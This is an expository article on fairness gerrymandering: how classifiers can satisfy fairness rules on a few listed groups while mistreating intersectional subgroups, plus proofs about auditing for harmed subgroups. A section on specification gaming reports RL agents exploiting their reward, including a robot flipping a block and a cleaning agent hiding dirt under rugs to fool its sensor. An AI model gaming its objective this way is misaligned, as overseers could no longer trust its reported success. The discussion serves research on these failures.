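# Fairness gerrymandering and the gaming of objectives defined over chosen groups

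## Group fairness rules and how they can be met without being fair

Many rules for fair automated decisions are open to a failure called fairness gerrymandering. These rules require some rate to be equal across a few chosen groups, such as men, women, Black people and white people. A system can meet that requirement exactly and still treat a subgroup within those groups, such as Black women, far worse than everyone else. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) named the problem. More generally, a designer who scores a system by averages over chosen groups learns little about how the system treats people within each group.

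### Classifiers and three rules for them

A classifier is a procedure that takes the facts about a case and returns one of a few answers. The simplest kind returns yes or no, for example on whether to grant a loan or flag a defendant as likely to reoffend. Engineers usually build a classifier by training. They give a program many past cases and their outcomes, and the program searches for a formula that would have predicted those outcomes with few errors. Many systems instead return a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the person will repay or reoffend, and someone then chooses a cut-off. A protected attribute is a characteristic on which law or common morality forbids discrimination. In US employment law, protected attributes include race, colour, religion, national origin and sex.

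Most research on group fairness focuses on three rules. One of them, statistical parity, requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups. For example, a bank that approves 60 of 200 male applicants must approve 30 of 100 female applicants. A bank can satisfy this rule whether or not the applicants it approves are the ones who would have repaid.

False positive rate parity requires that, among people for whom "no" was the right answer, the classifier be wrong equally often in each group. A court's tool that flags 20 of the 100 men who never reoffended satisfies the rule if it also flags 10 of the 50 women who never reoffended.

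Calibration requires that among people with a score of 0.7, seven in ten should have the predicted outcome. As a group rule, this must hold within each group. For example, if the score predicts whether someone will repay a loan, and 100 men and 50 women score 0.7, then 70 of the men and 35 of the women should repay.

These rules can conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) revisits a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score each defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that COMPAS labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended equally often in both groups. Both claims can be true, and some conflict of this kind is unavoidable when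 the two groups reoffend at different rates.

When two groups have different base rates, a useful classifier cannot satisfy both statistical parity and equal error rates of both kinds. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who have the outcome. Suppose the classifier answers yes to a share t of those who have the outcome and a share f of those who do not, with t and f the same in both groups. Each group's overall rate of yes answers is then p·t + (1 − p)·f, so the two groups' rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (t − f). With base rates of 50% and 30%, t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the overall rates are 50% and 38%. They are equal only if t = f, in which case the classifier's answers carry no information about the outcome. Calibration also conflicts with statistical parity, because a calibrated score averages out to the base rate in each group, so groups with different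 base rates cannot have the same distribution of scores. Calibration and equal error rates can hold together only if the score predicts perfectly. False positive rate parity alone is a weaker requirement and easier to combine with other rules, because it lets the false negative rate differ between groups.

Error rates can differ between groups without anyone having done wrong. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, construct an artificial example. A year ahead, a forecaster predicts the weather in two cities for ten winter days, giving a daily chance of rain of 80% in the first city and 20% in the second. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts were as good as one could hope for, but the sunny days in the first city had been given an 80% chance of rain and those in the second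 only 20%, and nobody could have identified the sunny days in advance. They take this as a reason to strengthen calibration instead of equalizing error rates. They also assume that the recorded outcomes are true, which is easier to accept for rain than for reoffending.

In the COMPAS dispute, both sides accepted the groups but disagreed about which rate to compare. Fairness gerrymandering can arise even when everyone agrees on the rate and base rates are identical. Matsui Smola and Smola prove a related result in which the two groups stay fixed and the list of criteria grows. They represent the difference between the groups' data as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space and each criterion as a direction in that space. The groups pass a criterion when the vector has no component in its direction. Finitely many directions cannot span the space, so two groups can pass every test on a finite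 list and still differ. They will then fail some criterion that isn't on the list, but it may be one that nobody would defend as a test of fairness, so the theorem leaves open whether anyone has been treated unfairly.

### Why the rules name only a few groups

Group fairness rules are popular in large part because they are easy to check, as Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*. An inspector needs only one estimate per group and can compare the estimates directly, without a view about which applicants in the population are alike or deserve the same treatment.

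The main alternative to group rules is to require that a classifier treat similar individuals similarly, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). Their rule uses a task-specific distance between every two people. The classifier may decide partly at random, but the probabilities it assigns to two people may differ by no more than the distance between them. If two loan applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage points. Unlike a rule about group averages, this protects each person. But someone has to supply the distance, and Dwork and colleagues count justifying the assumption that one is available among the most challenging parts of their proposal.

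So practice has mostly stayed with groups, usually ones defined by a single attribute. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) calls this marginal fairness, with all men as an example of a group, and contrasts it with intersectional fairness, which also covers combinations such as white women older than 60. Listing every combination works with two attributes, but ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 full combinations, and a dataset of 2,000 people has on average about two people in each. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) also notes that many of the subgroups contain too few people to estimate their rates reliably.

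### Black men and white women

Kearns and colleagues illustrate the danger with a population divided equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In each group, half the people have a positive true label and half have a negative one. The classifier accepts all Black men and white women and rejects everyone else.

| Group | Share of population | Accepted | Accepted among true negatives |
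|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Black women | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| White women | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| All men | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All women | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All Black people | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All white people | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier accepts every Black man and no white men, and each group makes up half of the men, so the acceptance rate for men is 50%. The same averaging gives 50% for women, Black people and white people. An inspector who compares these four groups finds perfect parity in both acceptance rates and false positive rates. Deciding each person's outcome by a fair coin toss would produce the same four rates, so the inspector could not tell the two procedures apart.

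For the four combinations of race and gender, the violation is as large as it can be. The overall acceptance rate is 50%, and each combination's rate is either 0% or 100%, the furthest possible from the overall rate. If acceptance means getting a loan, the classifier rejects all Black women and white men. If it means being flagged as high risk, all the false alarms fall on Black men and white women.

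Kearns and colleagues measure such violations by multiplying the gap by the subgroup's share of the relevant population, and call the result gamma-unfairness. For statistical parity, each combination here scores 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. The weighting deals with the problem of tiny samples, because a subgroup of three people can never score high. The drawback is that a classifier that refused every member of a subgroup making up 1% of the population, against an overall acceptance rate of 50%, would score only 0.005.

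Calibration has a similar loophole, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate with a mortgage lender. Suppose that in a community of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying and 80 have a 10% chance, for an average of 26%. If the lender's algorithm gives everyone in the community a score of 0.26, the score is perfectly calibrated for that community, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the lender rejects all 100, including the 20 who are likely to repay. This can happen without ill will, because an algorithm that maximizes the lender's returns may concentrate its learning where there is more to gain and use an average for everyone else.

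The classifier in the table is a teaching device, but ordinary training can produce similar unfairness. In *Combatting 'Fairness Gerrymandering' with Socially Conscious Algorithms*, Lerner (2018) reports an explanation from Aaron Roth, one of the four researchers behind the term. Engineers ask for equal false negative rates by race, by gender and by income at once. The program meets all three requirements, but the rate for poor Black women is extremely unfair. Each constraint reduces accuracy somewhat, and a program that minimizes error will satisfy the constraints in whatever way reduces accuracy least, which may mean concentrating the errors where the listed groups overlap. Kearns and colleagues report similar violations in their own experiments, which applied standard methods to real datasets.

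### From statistical parity to subgroup fairness

Before the term "fairness gerrymandering" existed, Dwork and colleagues argued in 2011 that statistical parity is too weak, giving three cases in which parity holds and the outcome is plainly unfair. In one, the most talented minority students go into engineering and the most talented majority students go into finance, but a recruiter who knows only the majority's habits hires from finance in both groups. In another, a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of the minority so that their failure can justify turning the group away later. In a milder variant, which they report from a personal communication, firms interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the strongest ones.

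The remaining case is the direct precursor of fairness gerrymandering. Parity for a group does not imply parity for its subsets, and Dwork and colleagues show how an advertiser could exploit this. Suppose the protected group is people with HIV, and a tenth of them have AIDS. The advertising network puts everyone with AIDS in one category, along with a randomly chosen tenth of the people without HIV. The advertiser then refuses to deal with anyone in that category. It refuses 10% of people with HIV and 10% of everyone else, so parity is exact even though it has excluded everyone with AIDS.

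Dwork and colleagues' case against statistical parity rests on the three examples, but later authors tend to cite an appendix titled "Catalog of Evils". The appendix is a general list of discriminatory practices that Dwork and colleagues wanted their own definition to prevent, though Kearns and colleagues, in their experimental study, describe it as showing how group definitions fail. Statistical parity by race would help to expose some of these practices, such as refusing service to neighbourhoods because mostly Black people live there.

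Parity is also the easiest group rule to exploit on purpose, according to the survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020). This is unsurprising, since the rule counts positive decisions regardless of who in each group receives them.

In 2016 Zhang and Neill tried to audit classifiers for discrimination against subgroups that nobody had specified in advance. They searched over all possible subgroups, which can produce false alarms because, among so many, some will appear mistreated by chance. Even without sampling error, any classifier that makes mistakes is "unfair" to the set of people it got wrong. A workable rule has to cover far more than a handful of groups, but far fewer than all possible ones.

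Two teams arrived at the same compromise independently, in papers that first circulated in November 2017. Both let the designer specify a large class of subgroups by a simple kind of description, such as every combination of attribute values, and require fairness on all of them at once. Kearns and colleagues did this for decisions, using statistical parity and error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues did it for scores, using calibration, and called the result multicalibration. If an auditor finds, after the fact, a set of people who did better than their scores predicted, the learning algorithm may have missed a pattern in the data, or those people may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues justify their rule by holding the algorithm responsible for every set that an efficient procedure could have identified from the data, and for no others. Kearns and colleagues also proved that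 checking a classifier against such a rule can be computationally hard in the worst case, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues found a similar obstacle to learning a multicalibrated score.

The word "gerrymandering" comes from elections, where a party draws district boundaries to pack its opponents' voters into a few districts, leaving them little influence elsewhere. In the fairness case, the rule lists the groups beforehand, and the classifier's harm is concentrated in intersections of those groups in a way that keeps the averages equal across the listed groups.

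### Specification and intent

Researchers who train artificial agents call a similar pattern specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, designers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues blame the designers' statement of the task, not the learning algorithm, which did its job.

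Specification gaming has a close parallel in group fairness, where the listed groups and the rate to equalize across them are the specification, and equal treatment is the intent. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a toy world in which a cleaning agent earns reward for every square that a sensor does not read as dirty. The trained agent covered dirt with rugs and put nothing in the bin, yet finished with a sensor score of 23 out of a possible 24. Before training it, Osei had compared two hand-written policies, one that always hid the dirt and one that always carried it away. Their average sensor scores were 24.0 and 23.9, so the sensor could not separate them, just as four marginal rates cannot separate a coin toss from a classifier that rejects every Black woman.

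One difference is that the robot was rewarded only for the height of the block, whereas a fairness rule usually constrains a system that is rewarded for accuracy. The harm to the unlisted subgroup is then a side effect of achieving parity with as little loss of accuracy as possible.

Kearns and colleagues write that fairness gerrymandering may be "intentional or inadvertent". Lerner gives a deliberate example, in which a racist country club owner complies with advertising rules by showing the club's advertisements only to minority families who live far away and could not afford the dues. The training program in Roth's account has no such purpose, though Roth also describes it as having "essentially cheated". Whether an unintended outcome should be called "gaming" is disputed.

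Judging how serious these problems are takes several kinds of evidence. Mathematical proofs can establish how large a violation a given list of groups permits and how much computation it may take to find the harmed subgroup, but they can't show how often real systems go wrong. Finding that out requires experiments that train ordinary models under ordinary constraints and then examine the results within each group, both for fairness rules and for other objectives that average over chosen groups. Audits of deployed systems can show whether actual patients, borrowers or defendants are harmed. Schools, employers and courts worked under group-based rules long before machine learning, and their record is evidence of how people behave once they know which groups count. Which groups ought to count has to be decided by moral and political argument, not measurement.

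## Proofs about what a rule on listed groups leaves free

Marginal fairness puts one condition on each yes-or-no attribute, but the number of intersectional subgroups doubles with every attribute added, so each addition gives a classifier more freedom to treat subgroups differently.

### Counting the free dimensions

Suppose race and gender are independent and evenly split, so that Black men, Black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter of the population. Call these four combinations cells, and write BM, BW, WM and WW for their acceptance rates. Parity by gender means BM + WM = BW + WW. Parity by race means BM + BW = WM + WW. Adding the two equations gives BM = WW, and subtracting one from the other gives WM = BW.

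So cells that differ in both race and gender must have equal rates. The two pairs' rates can still differ by anything from zero, as with a coin toss, to 100 percentage points, as with the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women.

With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2^d cells, and marginal fairness puts d linear constraints on their acceptance rates, leaving 2^d − d dimensions free. One is the overall acceptance rate, which a parity rule isn't meant to fix. The other 2^d − d − 1 are interactions, where the effect of one attribute on the rate depends on the values of others. Two attributes have one interaction, three have four, and ten have 1,013. Also requiring parity for every pair of the ten attributes would remove only 45 of the 1,013. In an extreme case, a classifier accepts people exactly when an even number of their ten attributes are "yes". If the attributes are independent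 and evenly split, it accepts 50% of any group defined by nine or fewer attributes, but either everyone or no one in each of the 1,024 cells.

Real cells are rarely equal in size, and a rule on listed groups protects the smallest ones least. Suppose a classifier accepts half of each listed group, but accepts 25 fewer Black women than half would be. It must then accept 25 extra Black men to keep the rate for Black people at 50%, 25 extra white women to keep the rate for women at 50%, and 25 fewer white men to balance both changes. The same number of decisions changes in every cell, so the rate changes most in the smallest cells. In a made-up population of 50 Black women, 50 Black men, 450 white women and 450 white men, the rates become 0% for Black women, 100% for Black men, 56% for white women and 44% for white men.

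Parity in the cells guarantees parity in the larger groups. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, show that a prediction that is independent of the attributes jointly is also independent of each one, although a prediction can be independent of each one and still depend on them jointly. Filippi, Zannone and Koshiyama (2023), in *Intersectional Fairness*, prove a version that also covers imperfect fairness. A larger group's rate is a weighted average of the rates in its cells, so it lies between the lowest and highest of those rates. The gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups therefore cannot grow when the description uses fewer attributes. For d yes-or-no attributes, Filippi and colleagues count 3^d groups, because a description can give each attribute as yes, no or unspecified. Ten attributes yield 59,049 groups, and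 exact parity in the 1,024 cells guarantees parity in all of these groups.

*A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025) gives a similar result for individual fairness, which it defines as giving the same output to any two cases that differ only in the protected attribute. In its example, the outcome occurs 90% of the time for one combination of two attributes and 75% of the time for another, but the rates average out to 79% when only one attribute is considered. A system can then be fair on each attribute separately and unfair on the pair. This depends on leaving the other attribute out of the description. If both are included and the requirement holds for every case, the system is also fair on the pair, because changing both attributes amounts to changing one and then the other.

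### Why an optimizer uses the freedom

A free dimension does no harm unless something pushes the classifier along it. In this constructed example, profit pushes it. The four cells are equal in size, and a lender earns an average of +1 from each accepted Black man, −5 from each Black woman, +4 from each white man and +1 from each white woman. The lender knows nothing else about the applicants and chooses an acceptance rate for each cell to maximize its total payoff. The table gives the payoff for one applicant per cell.

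| Rule | Black men | Black women | White men | White women | Payoff | Gap by race and by gender | Mean deviation of cell rates from overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 6 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Marginal fairness | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Equal rates in all cells | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without a rule, the lender rejects only Black women. Under marginal fairness, Black men and white women must have the same acceptance rate, and so must Black women and white men. Accepting the first pair brings in 1 + 1 = 2, while accepting the second brings in −5 + 4 = −1, so the lender accepts all of the first pair and none of the second. The gaps by race and by gender each fall from 50 points to zero. But Black women still get no loans, white men lose all of theirs, and the cells are further from the overall rate on average than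 before. Black women's shortfall against the overall rate shrinks from 75 points to 50, but only because the lender now accepts fewer people. Accepting everyone would also have satisfied the rule, but with a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

The lender profits from the loophole here because the totals for the two pairs have opposite signs. It would accept everyone if both totals were positive and no one if both were negative. When race and gender each add a fixed amount to the payoff, regardless of the other, the two totals are equal and the lender has no reason to treat the pairs differently. So the loophole is profitable only if race and gender interact in the payoffs strongly enough to give the totals opposite signs.

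Real lenders know more about each applicant, which makes some difference between the cells hard to avoid. If a lender may use race and gender and maximizes payoff under the two constraints, it accepts applicants whose expected payoff exceeds a threshold. The constraints shift that threshold by one amount for race and another for gender, and adjusting two amounts cannot in general equalize the rates of four cells. The differences may still be tiny. How often they are large depends on how payoffs vary in real data, which a proof cannot establish.

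### Calibration and the group average

Calibration leaves a different kind of freedom, because a score can satisfy it while ignoring differences within a group. Let p be a person's true probability of repaying, given everything the algorithm has to go on. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call a score α-calibrated on a group if, for every value v, the members with score v have an average p within α of v. The lender in the mortgage example satisfied this exactly by giving every member the group's average probability, which disadvantaged the members with a high p.

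Giving everyone the same score is the crudest way to do this. The lender could also divide the group into any blocks and give each person their block's average, and the scores would still be calibrated. This lets the lender exclude particular people. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and the lender wants to refuse an applicant who has a 90% chance of repaying. It can put that applicant in a block with two people whose chances are 20%. All three then score 0.43, and everyone else can keep an accurate score. Calibration limits this practice because the scores must still average out to the group's true rate. If the group's average chance of repaying is 60%, the lender cannot score everyone below 0.5.

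Multicalibration, a stronger rule from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, protects the qualified members if the group class contains a description that picks them out, because the score must then be calibrated on them as a separate group. The researchers point out that protecting every conceivable subgroup would essentially require perfect predictions, which no algorithm can learn from a small sample.

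### Gamma-unfairness and small subgroups

For decisions, Kearns and colleagues set a rule that caps gamma-unfairness at γ. For a subgroup g, let α(g) be its share of the population and β(g) the absolute difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. A classifier satisfies the rule if α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ for every g in the group class. In the version for false positive rates, β(g) is the absolute difference between those rates, and α(g) is the share of the whole population made up of members of g for whom "no" was the right answer.

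This definition also has a loophole, because it lets a subgroup's rate differ from the overall rate by up to γ/α(g). At γ = 0.01, the permitted gap is 2 points for half the population and 10 points for a tenth of it. For a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population, any gap is permitted. The false positive version permits larger gaps because it counts only the members for whom "no" was the right answer. If they are half of a 10% subgroup, the subgroup's weight is 5% and the permitted gap is 20 points.

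Kearns and colleagues accept this loophole because rates estimated from a few people are unreliable. If a perfectly fair classifier has an acceptance rate of p, the observed rate in a group of N people has variance p(1 − p)/N, a formula that Filippi and colleagues use. With 10,240 people spread evenly over 1,024 cells and p = 0.5, each cell has 10 people and a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so many cells would look badly treated by chance. Multiplying each gap by the group's size reduces this noise. Kearns and colleagues prove that the weighted gaps in a sample are close to the true ones for all subgroups at once. The error depends on the sample size and on how complex the group class is, but not on the size of the smallest subgroup.

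An unweighted rule can also be impossible to satisfy. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies algorithms that sort people into clusters and should spread each subgroup across the clusters in the same proportions as the whole population. A subgroup of one person must fall entirely in one cluster, so its proportions will be far from the population's whatever the algorithm does. Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem, since a subgroup of one always has a rate of 0% or 100%.

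Critics object that the weight discounts minorities, whom fairness rules exist to protect. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, illustrate this with a majority whose members have an 80% chance of a positive decision and a minority whose members have a 10% chance. If the minority's share of the population is q, its weighted gap is 0.7 × q(1 − q). That is 0.175 when the minority is half the population, 0.033 when it is 5% and 0.007 when it is 1%. Its members have the same 10% chance in all three cases, but the last case passes at γ = 0.01. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) repeats the objection and extends it to calibration-based rules. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' main results in fact use a minimum group size instead of a weight, but groups below the minimum still get no guarantee.

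The weight can also hide a change that affects nearly everyone. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (Molina and Loiseau, 2022) describes a population of 991 groups, one with 1% of the people and 990 with 0.1% each. At first the classifier accepts everyone in the large group and half of each small group. Then it accepts everyone in 495 of the small groups and no one in the other 495. For 99% of the population, the gap between their group's rate and the overall rate grows from half a point to about 50 points. The largest weighted gap stays at 0.00495 because the large group determines it both times. An auditor who also checked broader groups that combine many of the rejected ones could catch the change, so the example is mainly an argument against checking only the smallest groups.

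Foulds and colleagues propose differential fairness, a rule without the weight. For each possible decision, the probability of receiving it may differ between any two cells by a factor of at most e^ε. This extends the 80% rule in US employment regulations, under which a selection rate below 80% of another group's is evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to ε = 0.22. In the example of the majority and the minority, ε is 2.08 however small the minority is.

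Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that simply dropping the weight from Kearns and colleagues' rule would remove its statistical guarantees. Estimates of ε likewise need enough people in every cell, and an empty cell's rate is undefined. Adding a small assumed count to every cell fixes this, but Molina and Loiseau found that with many cells and few people, the assumed count largely determines the estimate. In their tests on samples of 2,000 records, the estimate hardly changed as the true value varied. An auditor with a fixed sample therefore has to choose between a measure that nearly ignores the smallest subgroups and one that cannot reliably estimate how they are treated.

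### When marginal fairness limits intersectional unfairness

Molina and Loiseau measure unfairness by the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' probabilities of receiving the same decision, taking the largest value over all pairs of groups. They prove that the marginal figures, which are easy to estimate, determine the intersectional one if the attributes are mutually independent both in the population and among the people who receive each decision. By Bayes' rule, a cell's acceptance rate is then the overall rate multiplied, for each attribute, by that attribute group's acceptance rate divided by the overall rate. Exact marginal fairness makes each of these factors equal to 1, so all cells have the same rate. If marginal fairness is only approximate, the largest intersectional log-ratio is at most the sum of the attributes' largest marginal log-ratios.

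Molina and Loiseau concede that these conditions almost never hold. For yes-or-no decisions, both can hold only if at most one attribute has a marginal gap. Suppose race and gender each had a marginal gap and were independent both among the accepted and among the rejected, as one condition requires. Race and gender would then be correlated in the whole population, which the other condition rules out.

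A variant that considers only acceptances is more useful. If the attributes are independent both in the population and among the accepted, their acceptance-rate ratios multiply exactly. Suppose four equal-sized cells have acceptance rates of 50% for white men, 40% for white women, 40% for Black men and 32% for Black women. Women's rate is 36% against men's 45%, which just meets the 80% rule, and the comparison by race gives the same figures, but Black women's rate is only 64% of white men's. With ten such attributes, each just meeting the 80% rule, the worst-off cell's rate would be 11% of the best-off cell's.

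Even when race and gender are independent in the population, a rule can have equal acceptance rates across races and across genders but unequal rates across their intersections. Molina and Loiseau give a counterexample with four equal cells, in which two diagonally opposite cells have acceptance rates of 25% and the other two have 75%. Every marginal gap is zero, but the higher cell rate is three times the lower. The example violates independence within each decision, since race and gender are correlated among the accepted.

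For the general case, they prove a bound that applies to most comparisons. It compares the rates of a randomly chosen decision in the cells of two randomly chosen people who received it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the log-ratio of those rates is no greater than the sum of the marginal log-ratios plus 2√2 × s\*/√δ. The quantity s\* measures how far the attributes are from independence, both in the population and among people who received the same decision, and is zero only when the attributes are independent in both. Because the bound can fail for up to a share δ of comparisons, it may not protect a very small subgroup, much as under gamma-unfairness.

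The bound is also loose. At δ = 0.1 the added term is about 8.9 × s\*. In the counterexample s\* is about 0.48, so the bound allows a ratio of about 70 where the true ratio is 3. Molina and Loiseau describe their bounds as not very effective and value them mainly for showing that dependence between attributes is what separates marginal from intersectional fairness.

Adding up the marginal log-ratios without correcting for dependence worked better as an estimate. Molina and Loiseau tested it on about 2.5 million records from the 1990 US census, using a classifier that predicted poverty and twelve selections of eight protected attributes. On average, the sum was reasonably close to the true intersectional figure. They improved the estimate further by combining some attributes into a single attribute with more values where they had enough data.

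On artificial data with ten attributes and randomly generated probabilities, the sum was close to zero and therefore useless, because each marginal rate averages over 512 cells and the differences between cells cancel out. If 1,024 cells of equal size had rates drawn at random between 0% and 100%, a typical marginal rate would be within about one point of 50%. So a classifier can come close to marginal fairness while treating the cells very differently, even without any optimization.

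### When fair subgroups add up to an unfair group

Filippi and colleagues' guarantee that fairness in the cells carries over to larger groups holds only for rules that cover every cell, including the small ones, and do not weight cells by size. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 40 people, ten in each of four cells. The classifier accepts nine of the ten people in each cell where the first attribute is 0, and one of the ten in each cell where it is 1. The overall acceptance rate is 50%, so each cell is 0.4 away from it, and weighting by the cell's share of the population reduces that gap to 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. When people are grouped by the first attribute alone, half the population has a rate of 90% and the other half 10%, each 0.4 away from the overall rate. Part of the difference between 0.1 and 0.4 arises because only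 the first figure is weighted. Weighting the second in the same way gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is still twice the figure for any cell.

The discrepancy grows with the number of attributes. Lee and colleagues take eight attributes and 256 people, one in each cell, and put everyone whose first attribute is 0 in one cluster and everyone else in another. Their weighted measure, which adds up the differences over both clusters, is 1/256 for every cell and 1/2 for the first attribute. With d attributes, a group defined by just one of them contains 2^(d−1) cells, so if each cell has a weighted gap of at most γ, the group's weighted gap is at most 2^(d−1) × γ. The example reaches this limit, since 128 × 1/256 is 1/2. Kearns and colleagues' rule avoids the problem if the group class also contains these larger groups, as it does when a description may leave some attributes unspecified.

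Leaving out small cells can have the same effect, because a marginal group may consist largely of small cells. The Communities and Crime dataset, which researchers often use to test fairness methods, describes 1,994 US communities. Lee and colleagues define 18 yes-or-no attributes for these communities, giving 262,144 possible cells. Only 1,180 of the cells contain any communities, and those contain 1.7 on average. At γ = 0.01, a cell with fewer than 20 communities cannot violate the weighted rule, however the classifier treats it, and a minimum size of 20 would remove the cell from the rule.

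For this reason, Kim and colleagues list the marginal groups alongside every subgroup above a minimum size. They also prove a bound on how far the unfairness measured in a sample can differ from the true figure. The bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of listed groups, but it is inversely proportional to the square root of the size of the smallest group. The list can therefore be very long, as long as no group on it is tiny.

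Adding tiny subgroups to the list does not reliably help them either. Kim and colleagues trained classifiers with and without their fairness method, using several minimum subgroup sizes, and compared each subgroup's results on new data. The largest subgroups did better with the method at every minimum size. Among the smallest 30% of subgroups, the changes varied widely and centred on zero or below, even when a lower minimum let the method include more of them.

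## Proofs about finding the harmed subgroup

A fairness rule that covers every intersectional subgroup protects people only if someone can check it. With ten yes-or-no attributes, a computer can quickly calculate the rates for all 59,049 groups. With twenty, there are about 3.5 billion. Linear threshold rules, which give each attribute a weight and select everyone whose total exceeds a cut-off, describe even more. An auditor cannot check this many subgroups one by one and has to search for the worst one.

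### What the auditor sees

Kearns and colleagues assume that the auditor has a sample of people and knows each person's protected attributes, true outcome and decision from the classifier. The classifier may also have used information that the auditor doesn't see and may not know about, such as consumer data that a credit scoring company bought. The auditor must either report that the classifier is fair or name a subgroup in the group class whose gamma-unfairness is too high. Kearns and colleagues call that subgroup a certificate of unfairness.

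The definition uses two limits, for example 0.05 and 0.04. If any subgroup's gamma-unfairness reaches 0.05, the auditor must name a subgroup with at least 0.04. If every subgroup is below 0.04, the auditor must report that the classifier is fair. If the largest gamma-unfairness of any subgroup falls between the two limits, either answer is acceptable. The auditor may fail with a small probability but must run in polynomial time, which rules out methods whose running time doubles with each added attribute. To audit false positive rates, the auditor runs the same search on only the people for whom "no" was the right answer.

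### Mistreatment makes decisions predictable

Suppose a bank accepts 500 of 1,000 applicants but only 40 of the 200 Black women. Their acceptance rate is 20%, compared with 50% overall, so their gamma-unfairness is 0.2 (their share of applicants) × 0.3 (the gap in rates) = 0.06. Someone who knows only the applicants' race and gender guesses that the bank rejected every Black woman and accepted everyone else. The guess is right for 160 Black women and 460 of the other 800 applicants, or 62% in all. If the bank had accepted half of every combination of race and gender, no guess based only on those attributes could have been right more than 50% of the time.

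The reasoning also works in reverse. Suppose an analyst trains a rule to predict the bank's decisions from protected attributes, and the rule is right 62% of the time. Since the bank accepts half of all applicants, the group the rule predicts will be rejected must have a gamma-unfairness of 0.06.

Kearns and colleagues prove two lemmas, one in each direction, connecting a subgroup's unfairness to how well a rule predicts the decisions. Let b be the overall acceptance rate. If b ≤ 1/2 and a subgroup has a gamma-unfairness of γ, then either membership or non-membership in the subgroup matches acceptance with probability at least b + γ. Conversely, if b ≥ 1/2 and a rule matches the decisions with probability at least b + γ, then either the people it predicts will be accepted or the people it predicts will be rejected have a gamma-unfairness of at least γ/2.

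When b is 1/2, both lemmas apply, and together they imply that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. A weak agnostic learner receives labelled examples and a class of rules. If some rule in the class predicts the labels clearly better than chance, the learner must find one that does at least slightly better than chance. The learning is called agnostic because no rule has to predict the labels perfectly. An auditor can give the learner the classifier's decisions as labels and turn the resulting rule into a certificate. A learner can give its labels to an auditor as decisions and use the resulting certificate as a rule.

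The lemmas give up some precision. In the bank example they guarantee only 56% accuracy from a gamma-unfairness of 0.06, and only 0.03 from an accuracy of 56%. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, derive an exact relation. If a subgroup has share α and acceptance rate r, and someone guesses that the classifier accepted exactly its members, then

accuracy = αb + (1 − α)(1 − b) + 2α(r − b).

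The first two terms are the accuracy the guess would have if membership and acceptance were unrelated. The last term is twice the weighted gap, with a minus sign if the subgroup does worse than average. At b = 1/2 the first two terms add up to 1/2 for a subgroup of any size, so the most accurate rule identifies the most unfair subgroup.

At other acceptance rates, an accurate rule may not identify a mistreated subgroup. If the bank accepts only 10% of applicants, a rule that predicts everyone will be rejected is 90% accurate but identifies no such subgroup. Hsu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only subgroups of the same size, for which the first two terms are constant, and repeating the search for a series of sizes.

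### Hard cases

Learning theorists had already shown that weak agnostic learning is hard for some very simple classes, and the equivalence implies that auditing these classes is hard too. Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time auditor works on every population, even when the group class contains only combinations of attribute values or only linear threshold rules. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a similar equivalence between weak agnostic learning and learning a multicalibrated score. However, Okoroafor (2026) reports in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* that, for some classes, estimating a given score's multicalibration error is harder than learning a multicalibrated score.

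A worst-case result might depend on unusual populations. Hsu and colleagues therefore studied linear threshold subgroups in a simple population, where each attribute is a measurement that follows a bell curve independently of the others. Auditing is still hard there if Learning With Errors is hard, as cryptographers widely believe. Learning With Errors is the problem of telling noisy equations in a secret list of numbers from random ones.

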